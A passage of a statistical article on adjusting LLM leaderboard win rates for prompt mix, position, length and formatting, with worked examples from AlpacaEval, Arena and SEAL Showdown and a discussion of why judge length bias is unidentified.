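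In an invented example, A beats the common opponent on 290 of 500 prompts and B beats it on 265, a difference of 5 percentage points. Treating the two win rates as independent gives a standard error of 3.14 points and a 95% interval from −1.2 to 11.2. If both models win on 203 of the prompts, only A wins on 87, only B wins on 62, and neither wins on 148, the standard error of the paired difference is 2.43 points. The interval then runs from 0.2 to 9.8, so the same verdicts narrowly support the conclusion that A is better.

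Questions that come in related groups need a further correction to the standard error, with or without pairing.

### Reweighting to a target mix of prompts

Adjusting for topic can change a win rate when the evaluator knows what mix of prompts matters and the test set has a different one. Suppose the company choosing between A and its rival expects 20% of its customers' requests to be about coding and 80% about writing. A's win rate for that company is

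0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

The regression gives the same answer if the analyst measures z from the target average of 0.2 instead of the sample average of 0.4. The 58% and 54% figures apply to two different populations of prompts, so neither is a corrected version of the other.

Reweighting usually reduces precision. The standard error of the 54% is 2.40 points, because writing prompts now carry 80% of the weight but make up only 60% of the sample. If the evaluator had sampled 100 coding prompts and 400 writing prompts from the start, the standard error would have been 2.20 points. The loss can be much larger when a topic is rare in the test set but heavily weighted in the target. Ten legal prompts that carry 30% of the weight would alone add about 4.7 points of standard error if A won half of them.

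The result also depends on how prompts are labeled. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in October 2025 Arena removed prompts that only resembled code, such as text with markdown, from its coding category and applied the change to past votes. Difficulty is harder to label than topic. An evaluator can judge it from the prompt alone or from the results of models outside the comparison. If the evaluator defines a hard prompt as one where A or B gave a poor answer, difficulty becomes a post-answer covariate.

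An organization often doesn't know the target mix exactly but can estimate it fairly precisely from a large stock of earlier prompts. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a stock to reduce the noise in the results of a small new evaluation. It first uses past cases that experts also labelled to estimate how reliable each annotator is. It then applies a control variate, a quantity whose average is already known well enough to show whether the new sample is unusual.

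For a simple win rate, the second step works like this. Suppose the 500 prompts are a random draw from the same traffic as 20,000 earlier ones, of which 36% were about coding. The new sample happened to contain 40%. A's win rate is 20 points higher on coding, so the sample was slightly lucky for A, and the adjusted win rate is

58% − 20 × (0.40 − 0.36) = 57.2%

HERO's first step produces something more complicated than an average, so Ruan and colleagues place the correction inside the equation that defines their estimate, μ:

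average of ψ(μ) − γ(X̄ − m) = 0

Here ψ(μ) measures how much each item's labels raise or lower the estimate, X̄ is the covariate's average in the new sample, m is its average in the historical data, and γ is the slope from regressing ψ on the covariate. If ψ is y − μ, this reduces to the calculation above.

On two datasets from a company that evaluates models for generating 3D objects, the control variate lowered the standard deviation of the estimate by about 5% to 10%. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the covariate has a comparable distribution in both periods. That is a reasonable assumption for prompts drawn from stable traffic. It is riskier for one of the two datasets, which used a post-answer covariate, GPT-5's label for each generated object. If a new model produced fewer defects, the average label would change, and the correction would pull the estimate back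 towards the defect rate of older models.

A language model could supply a safer covariate by reading only the prompt and predicting which model will win. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, recommend using AI predictions in trials as ordinary covariates, and they show that regression adjustment is a control variate with a fitted slope. Within each treatment group, this adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between prediction and outcome. Useless predictions get a slope near zero and do essentially no harm. Fixing the slope at 1 instead can increase the variance when the predictions are poor.

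For an evaluator with 500 judged prompts and 20,000 unjudged ones, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the variance by almost 9%. Without the unjudged prompts, adjusting for the predictions would leave the win rate unchanged, as would adjusting for any other prompt feature.

### Arenas, where different models see different prompts

Each visitor to an arena brings a new prompt, so two models never get quite the same set. Random pairing keeps the sets similar for models that are available at the same time, but models are added and removed, and the mix of prompts changes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it started counting those votes. These votes skew towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following, and a model that left the site before March has none of them.

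Suppose models A and B are equally good. Against a third model, C, each wins 70% of comparisons on coding prompts and 50% on writing prompts. Coding prompts make up 60% of the comparisons between A and C but only 20% of those between B and C. Overall, A beats C 62% of the time and B beats C 54% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results puts A 57 rating points above B. This gap comes entirely from the mix of prompts, and it is almost as large as the gap between first and tenth place in the Arena-Rank example.

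To adjust for topic in the Bradley-Terry regression, the analyst has to give every model a separate strength for each topic and then average the predicted results with stated weights. This is equivalent to Lin's interaction. In the example, A and B come out equal on both coding and writing, so they are equal for any mix of the two topics. Adding only a column for topic would not work. The regression predicts whether the answer on the left wins, and both answers have the same topic, so the column could only measure whether answers on the left do better on coding prompts.

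Estimating separate model strengths for each kind of prompt takes many votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, report that requests for SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They say a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which would mean collecting around a million votes in total. They instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to read a prompt and output a strength for each of 130 models, so that the strengths for one prompt also draw on votes for similar prompts. They then tested it on 41,507 unseen votes. A single overall leaderboard predicted these votes better than a coin flip, and the best prompt-specific model improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. An overall ranking evidently leaves out a good deal about which model suits which prompt.

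### Position and earlier turns

Position differs from topic because it favours one answer over the other, so a single extra term can represent it. *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data based on Orthogonal Rules* (2024) gives the formula, comparing the effect to a sports team's home-court advantage. If model i is in the favoured position,

P(i beats j) = e^(α + β_i) / (e^(α + β_i) + e^(β_j))

The α is the same for every pair of models, and it is zero if position doesn't matter. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) lists presentation order alongside other influences on a verdict, including the judge's experience, mood and time pressure. These others are also fixed before the models answer, but they behave like topic. An experienced judge has no reason to prefer the left-hand answer, so experience matters only if experienced judges like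 some models more than other judges do.

Frick and colleagues found very little position bias in ordinary Arena votes. But when Arena began in May 2026 to count the battles it inserted into one-model chats, it reported two biases in them and added a term for each to the Bradley-Terry regression.

The first bias favoured the model on the left. Arena corrected it with a term called *is_direct_battle*, which marks the votes from inserted battles. Since the regression predicts whether the model on the left wins, the coefficient on this term acts as an α for only those votes.

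The second bias favoured models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the chat. The term *same_org_indicator* adjusts for this. Without it, the organizations whose chatbots visitors choose most often would benefit from the bias most often.

Neither model can influence the earlier turns, because they were written before either replied. But unlike topic, whether a model comes from the same company as the chatbot in those turns depends on which model Arena draws. The advantage of a shared company may arise because visitors favour the style of the company whose chatbot they chose, or because a model is better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model began. The adjustment removes both effects, even though the second would benefit someone who always uses one company's models. That seems right for a ranking meant to describe how models perform in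 a fresh conversation.

Neither term accounts for the shift towards harder prompts and coding. Doing so requires estimating a separate strength for each model by topic or difficulty, or at least stating which mix of prompts the ranking describes.

### Why adjusted ratings spread out

Adding a covariate to a Bradley-Terry regression can widen the estimated gap between two models even when the covariate is perfectly balanced and there is no bias to remove. This widening is easy to mistake for a finding. The FDA illustrates the effect with a hypothetical trial in which half the patients test positive for a biomarker. In the table, the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds on the drug divided by the odds on placebo.

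| Patients | Success on placebo | Success on drug | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the biomarker | 33.3% | 80.0% | 8.0 |
| Without the biomarker | 4.0% | 25.0% | 8.0 |
| Everyone | 18.7% | 52.5% | 4.8 |

The drug multiplies the odds of success by 8 in both halves of the population, but by only 4.8 in the population as a whole. Both figures are correct. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility. It arises because odds and percentages are not proportional. The overall success rates, with and without the drug, are averages of the rates in the two halves, and converting those averages into odds gives a smaller ratio. Differences between percentages do average across the halves. The drug raises the success rate by 46.7 points in one half and 21 in the other, and the overall rise of 33.8 points is the average of the two, apart from rounding.

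Bradley-Terry strengths are logarithms of odds, so ratings are non-collapsible too. Suppose A's strength gives it odds of 3 to 1 over B, and the judge's position preference multiplies the left-hand answer's odds by 3. A wins 90% of contests when it is on the left (9 to 1) and 50% when it is on the right (1 to 1). If A is on the left half the time, it wins 70% overall. On the rating scale that Zilinskas and colleagues describe, A leads by 147 points in a regression without a position term and by 191 points in one with it, even though the models are the same and position favored neither overall.

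Subtracting an unadjusted rating from an adjusted one is therefore a poor way to measure how much bias the adjustment removed, because part of the change may correct for imbalance and part may be this stretching of the scale. In a trial that Kahan and colleagues describe, adjusting for the amount of fluid around patients' lungs at the start changed the logarithm of the odds ratio for needing surgery from −1.14 to −1.46. The treated patients had started with more fluid, so some of the change probably corrected for that chance imbalance and the rest was stretching, but the two coefficients don't show how much each contributed. The standard error also rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.87. With yes-or-no outcomes, adjustment usually gains power by moving the estimate further from zero, not by narrowing the confidence interval.

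The remedy is to convert the adjusted results back into average probabilities before comparing them. The FDA describes one reliable method, called g-computation or standardization. In a trial it works as follows:

1. Fit a logistic regression of the outcome on treatment and the baseline covariates named in advance.
2. Use it to predict every patient's chance of success on the drug, including patients who actually received placebo.
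3. Average these predictions over all patients.
4. Predict every patient's chance of success on placebo in the same way.
5. Average those predictions too.
6. Compare the two averages, as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio.

In the FDA's example, step 3 averages 80.0% and 25.0% to get 52.5%, and step 5 gives 18.7%. Step 6 then gives an odds ratio of 4.8 for the whole population, while the regression coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.0.

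To compare two models by g-computation, the evaluator fits the regression with its position and topic terms, predicts A's chance of beating B on every prompt in the target set, once with A on the left and once with A on the right, and averages all the predictions. In the example with the biased judge, this gives (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%, or 147 rating points, which is directly comparable with the unadjusted gap. If A had been on the left in 80% of contests, the raw win rate would have been 82%. G-computation would still give 70%, and the difference of 12 percentage points would be the effect of the imbalance.

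Averaging the predictions is necessary even for the 500 coding and writing prompts. A logistic regression on topic predicts that A wins 58.4% of contests at the average value of the topic column, but its predictions over the 500 prompts average exactly 58%. This gap is small, but it grows as the covariate predicts the verdict more strongly.

For a leaderboard of many models, Frick and colleagues also average the predicted win probabilities for each pair of models over the target prompts, then fit one ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the averages. The averages don't follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, even if the results on each prompt do, so the final ratings are only a best fit.

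The best fit depends on how much weight each pair of models receives. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines its target as the best-fitting strengths for a fixed distribution of prompts with every pair weighted equally. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) achieves equal weights with real votes by dividing each vote by its pair's share of the total. Without a rule like these, the pairs compared most often dominate the fit, and two evaluators who agree on every pair's win rate can still publish different ratings.

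## Fitting a length-controlled or format-controlled win rate

Evaluators adjust for length and formatting much as Arena adjusts for position, by adding columns to a logistic regression. But the models under test wrote the text that these columns measure, so the result is at best an estimate of the equal-length preference. The two best-known versions, AlpacaEval's length control and Arena's style control, measure length differently. AlpacaEval also gives each model its own length coefficient, while Arena uses one for all models. Either difference can change a win rate by several points.

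### The AlpacaEval regression

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one, and a judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark at first had no length correction, because people in its data had length preferences similar to the judge's. Dubois and colleagues added one in 2024, after the leaderboard showed that models could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that would probably not work on people.

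For model m, baseline b and instruction x, their regression is

P(m beats b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

where logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u). The first term is the difference in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The adjustment will remove the second term. In it, Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and levels off at 1 and −1. One standard deviation of extra length raises tanh(Δ / s) from 0 to 0.76, and two more raise it only to 0.995. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly the verdicts on model m vary with the length of its answers.

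In the third term, γ_x measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty matters for model m. The tested model doesn't affect how hard the instruction is for the baseline, so this term works like a pre-answer covariate and is included to improve precision.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit one regression to the verdicts on all the models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the 805 values of γ_x.
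2. For each model separately, fit θ_m, φ_m and ψ_m to that model's 805 verdicts, treating γ_x as known. The baseline never changes, so its own coefficients drop out.
3. Set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, predict the probability of a win on each instruction, and average the predictions.

A leaderboard of 128 models requires estimating 1,189 coefficients, three for each model and one for each instruction, from about 103,000 verdicts. Because step 2 treats each model separately, adding a new model doesn't change published scores. Step 3 averages probabilities, as g-computation does, so the result is on the same scale as an ordinary win rate.

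Suppose that a model has a model term of 0.10 and a length coefficient of 0.8, that the instruction term is zero, and that tanh(Δ / s) is 0.4 on every prompt, which means its answers are about 0.42 standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Its raw win rate is

logistic(0.10 + 0.8 × 0.4) = logistic(0.42) = 60.3%

and its length-controlled win rate is

logistic(0.10) = 52.5%

The regression attributes about three-quarters of the model's lead over an even split to length.

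The formula preserves two properties of a raw win rate. A model compared with itself scores exactly 50%, because all three terms are then zero. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every term, and the win rate becomes 100% minus its old value, so the 52.5% becomes 47.5%. Simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by answer length, generally lose these properties.

The length coefficient comes from comparing prompts where the model wrote relatively long responses with prompts where it wrote relatively short ones. Setting Δ to zero therefore predicts the win rate for pairs that happen to be equally long. For models C and D, this prediction was 20%, while the correct value was 50%.

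### What length control changed

Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer concisely, normally and in as much detail as possible, and compared each set of answers with the baseline's normal answers. Win rates for five of the six models appear below, in percent.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Normal: raw | Normal: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
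| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranges from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on one added sentence of instruction. Length control narrows that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also reduces this sensitivity, called gameability, from 25% to 10%, measured as a normalized standard deviation across the three instructions.

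The improvement is uneven in percentage points. Mixtral's range almost disappears, but the June 2023 GPT-4's only narrows from 13.8 points to 12.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's widens from 5.4 to 6.2, though its win rates also roughly doubled. Some of the remaining range may reflect real differences in quality, since a brief answer can leave out something useful.

Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for this gain is suggestive but not strong. When Dubois and colleagues resampled the data to test the difference, the p-value was 0.07. Arena's voters also favor long answers, but GPT-4 Turbo's judgments probably favored them more, which would explain why removing the effect of length improved agreement.

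A later comparison suggests that the gain from length control depends on which Arena ranking serves as the standard. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena's February 2024 ranking from 0.927 to 0.975, but raised its correlation with the August 2024 ranking, which covered more models, only from 0.944 to 0.953. When the August ranking was also adjusted for length, the correlation rose from 0.917 to 0.969.

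Length control helped models with short responses most. It raised the June 2023 GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, which averaged 2,616 characters, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and fell eight places. The controlled win rate still depends on the judge. The June 2023 GPT-4 scored 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and 34.3% with Mistral Large, although the five models compared kept the same order under all three judges tested.

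### Gaining credit by cutting answers short

Correcting for length creates a new way to manipulate the score, because the correction raises the score of a model whose short answers lose. To test this, Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length.

The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. The short answers nearly always lost and the full-length ones nearly always won, so the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted far more wins at equal length.

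To limit this, Dubois and colleagues regularized the length coefficient φ_m by penalizing large values during fitting. The fit then attributes poor results to low model strength as far as possible, and only the remainder to length. This reduced the score of the truncated answers to 12.2%, and they found no noticeable effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated to raise the score.

The penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw figure. The attack would have failed in practice even without the penalty, because every version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard scored at least 30% with its answers intact. The test is more useful for showing that the regression can credit a model with wins it never came close to earning when the only pairs of equal length are ones it was bound to win.

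### Arena's style control

Li and colleagues introduced style control in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. They add four columns to Arena's Bradley-Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic[(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

The four z's compare the two answers' length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and their numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The software estimates the β's and γ's together, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone. Arena publishes the β's as ratings instead of averaging predicted probabilities, so part of any change in a rating may come from the stretching of the coefficients that occurs when any covariate is added.

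Each z starts as a relative difference:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

LMSYS explains the choice with an example. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while one of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, although both gaps are 20 tokens. The formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. AlpacaEval's version depends only on the gap, so it treats the two pairs alike. When the relative difference is applied to formatting, though, one bold word against none oddly gives the maximum value of 1, the same as twenty against none. If neither answer has any bold text, the ratio is 0/0 and the analyst has to assign a value, with zero the natural choice.

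The analysts then normalize each relative difference so that the coefficients are comparable. The coefficient for length was 0.249, much larger than those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If normalizing gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as it usually does, then a one-standard-deviation lead in length raises an answer's odds of winning by 28%, equivalent to 43 rating points. The same lead was equivalent to 14 points on the French site Compar:IA, although the two analyses define the features differently.

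Leaving length out of the regression raises the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111 and the coefficient for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Heavily formatted answers also tend to be long, so without length in the regression, the formatting coefficients include some of its effect. Adjusting for formatting alone therefore also removes some of the effect of length.

The effect on ranks in August 2024 was large for some models. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

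| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models shared 6th place before the adjustment and ranged from 4th to 18th afterwards. On Arena's subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to joint 1st and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rise substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it rose only one place on hard prompts.

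Many users complained at the time that small models such as GPT-4o mini ranked too high and Claude too low, and these changes are consistent with that complaint. This makes the adjusted ranking more plausible. But it is weak evidence that the adjustment removed only style, because an adjustment that also removed some real quality could have produced the same reordering.

### One length coefficient or many

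AlpacaEval estimates φ_m from one model's verdicts, while Arena estimates γ₁ from the votes on all models. Arena's shared coefficient is much more precise, and a single developer can do little to change it. But Arena has to assume that a given difference in length has the same effect for every model, opponent and prompt.

AlpacaEval's separate coefficients avoid that assumption, but they can penalize the wrong models. Suppose that model E writes longer answers only when they have more content, while model F pads its answers at random and the judge ignores the padding. E's longer answers win more often than its shorter ones, so φ_E is large and the adjustment removes much of the credit for the extra content. F's longer answers do no better, so φ_F is close to zero and F keeps its score. A shared coefficient would lie between the two, so it would remove less credit from E but would also lower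 F's score, even though padding hadn't raised it.

Separate coefficients are probably the better choice when an evaluator has many verdicts on each model and reason to think that the judge's response to length varies. A shared coefficient is probably better when the evaluator mainly wants to remove one judge's general preference for length.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high position on the leaderboard run by Arena, then called LMArena. But the ranked model was an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version ranked second without style control and fifth with it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena called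 it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models often differed only marginally in score, so the fall in rank exaggerates the difference between the versions. Even so, adjusting for length and markdown had moved the experimental version by only three places.

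The rest of the gap has two plausible explanations. The customized version may have appealed to voters through features that the regression did not include, such as its tone, or it may have given better answers to the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask. The rankings can't separate the two. Later that month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and sentiment to the regression, and length still had by far the largest coefficient.

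The more direct remedy was a rule about which models may appear. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer who offers a model on the site before release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest the released version. Regression could not have replaced this rule, because the customized model's score, however well adjusted, would still have misled buyers of the standard model.

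### How Arena uses style control now

Arena still adds features to the Bradley-Terry model to control for style, according to its *FAQ*. In 2026, Arena released a dataset of past leaderboards. It includes versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for web development, images and video.

Style control appears to be the default for ordinary chat. In August 2025 Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects on search answers. This implies that style control was the default elsewhere. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmarks, labelled the style-controlled text leaderboard the "default view" in October 2026. The exception for search is sensible. By making it, Arena also acknowledged that one set of style coefficients doesn't suit every kind of prompt,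 which could be a problem within the text leaderboard too.

The adjustment could easily determine the order of the current leaders. According to LLM Reference's copy of the text leaderboard of 22 October 2026, only 21.6 points separated first place from tenth. If the length coefficient is still near its 2024 value, a model could gain or lose about that much by writing answers half a standard deviation longer than its opponents'.

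### Adjusting for loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that interrupts ordinary chats and asks the user to compare the current model's next answer with another model's. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Scale AI's regression includes differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time, along with terms for position and for which model was already in the conversation.

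The table gives some of the resulting ranks. "Thinking" marks a version that works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
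| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Adjusting for markdown is well justified here. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, so its formatting partly reflected how Scale AI had connected to the model. Adjusting for markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but the other two adjustments cancelled the gain.

Adjusting for loading time is harder to justify. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that they associate a long wait with careful work. But slow answers often come from models that spend longer reasoning, and Scale AI found that the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Loading time may therefore be a proxy for real quality, much as length is. Scale AI acknowledges that unmeasured confounders could explain the association.

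The report concludes that extra thinking brings little benefit in everyday conversation. The lower ranks of thinking models after the adjustment are poor evidence for this, because the adjustment may have removed the benefit. Scale AI's direct comparisons between thinking and ordinary versions of the same model, grouped by prompt difficulty, are much better evidence. In those comparisons, thinking made little difference on easy prompts, which were the most common.

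### Estimating the length effect without a formula

Both main regressions assume a shape for the effect of length. The method that Huang and colleagues propose lets the data determine the shape. They developed it for reward models, which give each answer a score and which developers use to train language models, and they also applied it to GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval. They treat each score as the sum of two parts:

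score = quality + bias(length)

Locally weighted regression estimates the bias at a given length by fitting a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. Repeating this at every length traces a curve, which is then subtracted from the scores.

Suppose a long answer scores 2.4 and a short one 2.0, while answers of those lengths average 1.9 and 1.2. The long answer leads by 0.4, but the curve predicts a lead of 0.7 from length alone. The corrected lead is −0.3, so the short answer wins.

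The calculation is valid only if quality doesn't vary with length on average, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. If longer answers tend to be better, the curve includes some of that quality and the correction removes it. They offer a way to subtract only part of the curve, but the analyst has to decide how much. The method also lacks model terms, so if the strongest models on a leaderboard write the longest answers, the difference in strength between models becomes part of the curve. AlpacaEval's and Arena's regressions can assign that difference to the models.

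Across 33 reward models, the correction still raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which the better answer is known, by an average of 3.1 points, and lowered it by about one point at worst. A fixed penalty per character raised accuracy by 2.2 points. On AlpacaEval, the rankings produced by local regression and by the original length control correlated almost equally with Arena's February 2024 ranking (0.974 and 0.975). The assumed tanh shape therefore does little harm to the overall ranking, although it can greatly affect the comparison between two particular models.

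### When two models never write equally long answers

The earlier worked example had a transformed length difference of exactly 0.4 on every prompt. No regression could have found the coefficients from such data, because very different pairs of coefficient values predict the same verdicts.

| Model term | Length coefficient | Predicted raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
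| 0.42 | 0 | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| −0.38 | 2.0 | 60.3% | 40.6% |

Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would not help. A penalty on the length coefficient would make the software return the first row, but that result would come from the penalty, not the data.

In practice the length difference varies from prompt to prompt, so the software can estimate a slope. But it may have to extrapolate well beyond the data, a problem statisticians call a lack of overlap. Suppose that model B's answers are always 1,000 characters long. On 400 prompts A's answer is 300 characters longer and A wins 60% of the time, and on another 400 it is 1,100 characters longer and A wins 64%. A's raw win rate is 62%, and there are no pairs of equal length. The analyst could fit a logistic regression with the length difference measured in any of three ways.

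| Measure of the length difference | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|
| Tanh of the standardized difference, as in AlpacaEval | 52.6% |
| Difference divided by the sum, as in Arena | 57.6% |
| Difference in characters | 58.5% |

All three regressions reproduce the observed 60% and 64% exactly, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer one to another. The tanh version gives the lowest figure because it is steepest near zero, where this comparison has no data.

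Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the raw win rate is 58.6% to 65.4%. For the controlled win rate in the tanh version, it is about 36% to 68%, even assuming the tanh shape is correct. Publishing 52.6% without an interval would suggest that A is barely better than B, when these verdicts are also compatible with a clear lead for either model.

Some comparisons on AlpacaEval's leaderboard are probably of this kind. Answers from Falcon 7B, a small open model, averaged 478 characters, less than a quarter of the baseline's 2,049. Its controlled win rate of 4.0% is a prediction about answers more than four times as long as its usual ones, and nobody knows whether it could have written useful answers of that length.

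With a shared coefficient, Arena can estimate the effect of length from pairs of models whose response lengths overlap and apply it to a pair whose lengths don't. The interval will be narrower, but only because the method assumes that length has the same effect for every pair. If other models' votes gave a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.8 in the worked example, the same raw win rate of 60.3% would give a controlled win rate of 56.5%.

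Before fitting any of these regressions, an evaluator should count how many pairs of answers are within, say, 10% of each other in length, and check whether those pairs come from unusual prompts. If there are almost no such pairs, the controlled win rate depends mostly on the choice of formula, and it is more informative to publish the raw win rate next to the two models' average lengths.

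## Testing whether an adjustment removes bias or quality

Counting the pairs of answers with similar lengths shows whether a length coefficient is based on data or extrapolation. Even with many such pairs, the coefficient may measure the judge's preference for long answers, the extra quality of those answers, or both. An evaluator needs independent information about quality to distinguish these effects, because the verdicts alone are not enough. A few dozen trusted labels are often enough to detect a harmful correction, but they recover only part of the benefit of a good one.

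### Trading quality against length bias

Xu and colleagues, whose comparison of fifteen judges found a taste for elaboration mainly in the cheap ones, also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from such comparisons. They rank individual answers, not models. Answer i has a quality θ_i and a fixed feature x_i, such as its length. When the judge sees answer a first and answer b second,

P(a beats b) = logistic[θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ]

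where c is the judge's length bias and κ its preference for the first position. Now pick any number δ, add δx_i to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from c. The quality difference rises by δ(x_a − x_b) and the length term falls by the same amount:

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

Every predicted probability stays the same, so no set of verdicts on these answers can favor one value of c over another.

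Suppose that a judge compares a long answer (x = 1) with a short one (x = 0) many times, in both orders, and prefers the long one 73% of the time after allowing for position. Since logistic(1) is 73%, the quality difference and the length bias must add up to 1. They can do so in any of these ways:

| Quality of long answer minus short | Length bias | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
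| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% |

In the first row, the long answer is better and the judge has no length bias. In the last row, the long answer is worse, but the judge's bias toward length more than offsets its lower quality.

Adding more answers doesn't help. Comparisons within the long answers or within the short answers show which is best in each group, but every comparison of a long answer with a short one includes c. The comparisons therefore leave one number undetermined, the average gap in quality between long and short answers, and a length adjustment depends on it.

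Statisticians call a coefficient like c unidentified. The position preference κ is identified, because the judge can compare the same two answers in both orders, which changes their position but not their quality or length.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the result on real verdicts from four open judges. They fixed c at each of a range of values, fitted the qualities and position preference, and recorded how well the model fitted. In all 48 combinations of judge and answer set, the fit was the same at every value of c to four decimal places. The sets ranged from 240 to 6,320 comparisons, and the larger ones gave no more information about c. The fit depended on c only when the researchers specified in the model which answers were short and long versions of the same content.

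The researchers say that none of this would surprise a psychometrician. They object that people who correct language-model judges report the coefficient as though they had estimated it.

### How a prior fills the gap

Software will still return a single value of c if the analyst adds a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. A common choice penalizes large values of both quality and bias. The verdicts determine only each answer's apparent quality, φ_i = θ_i + c·x_i, apart from an arbitrary zero point. With N answers, Xu and colleagues show that the prior then splits φ by setting

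c = λN·Cov(φ, x) / [λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²]

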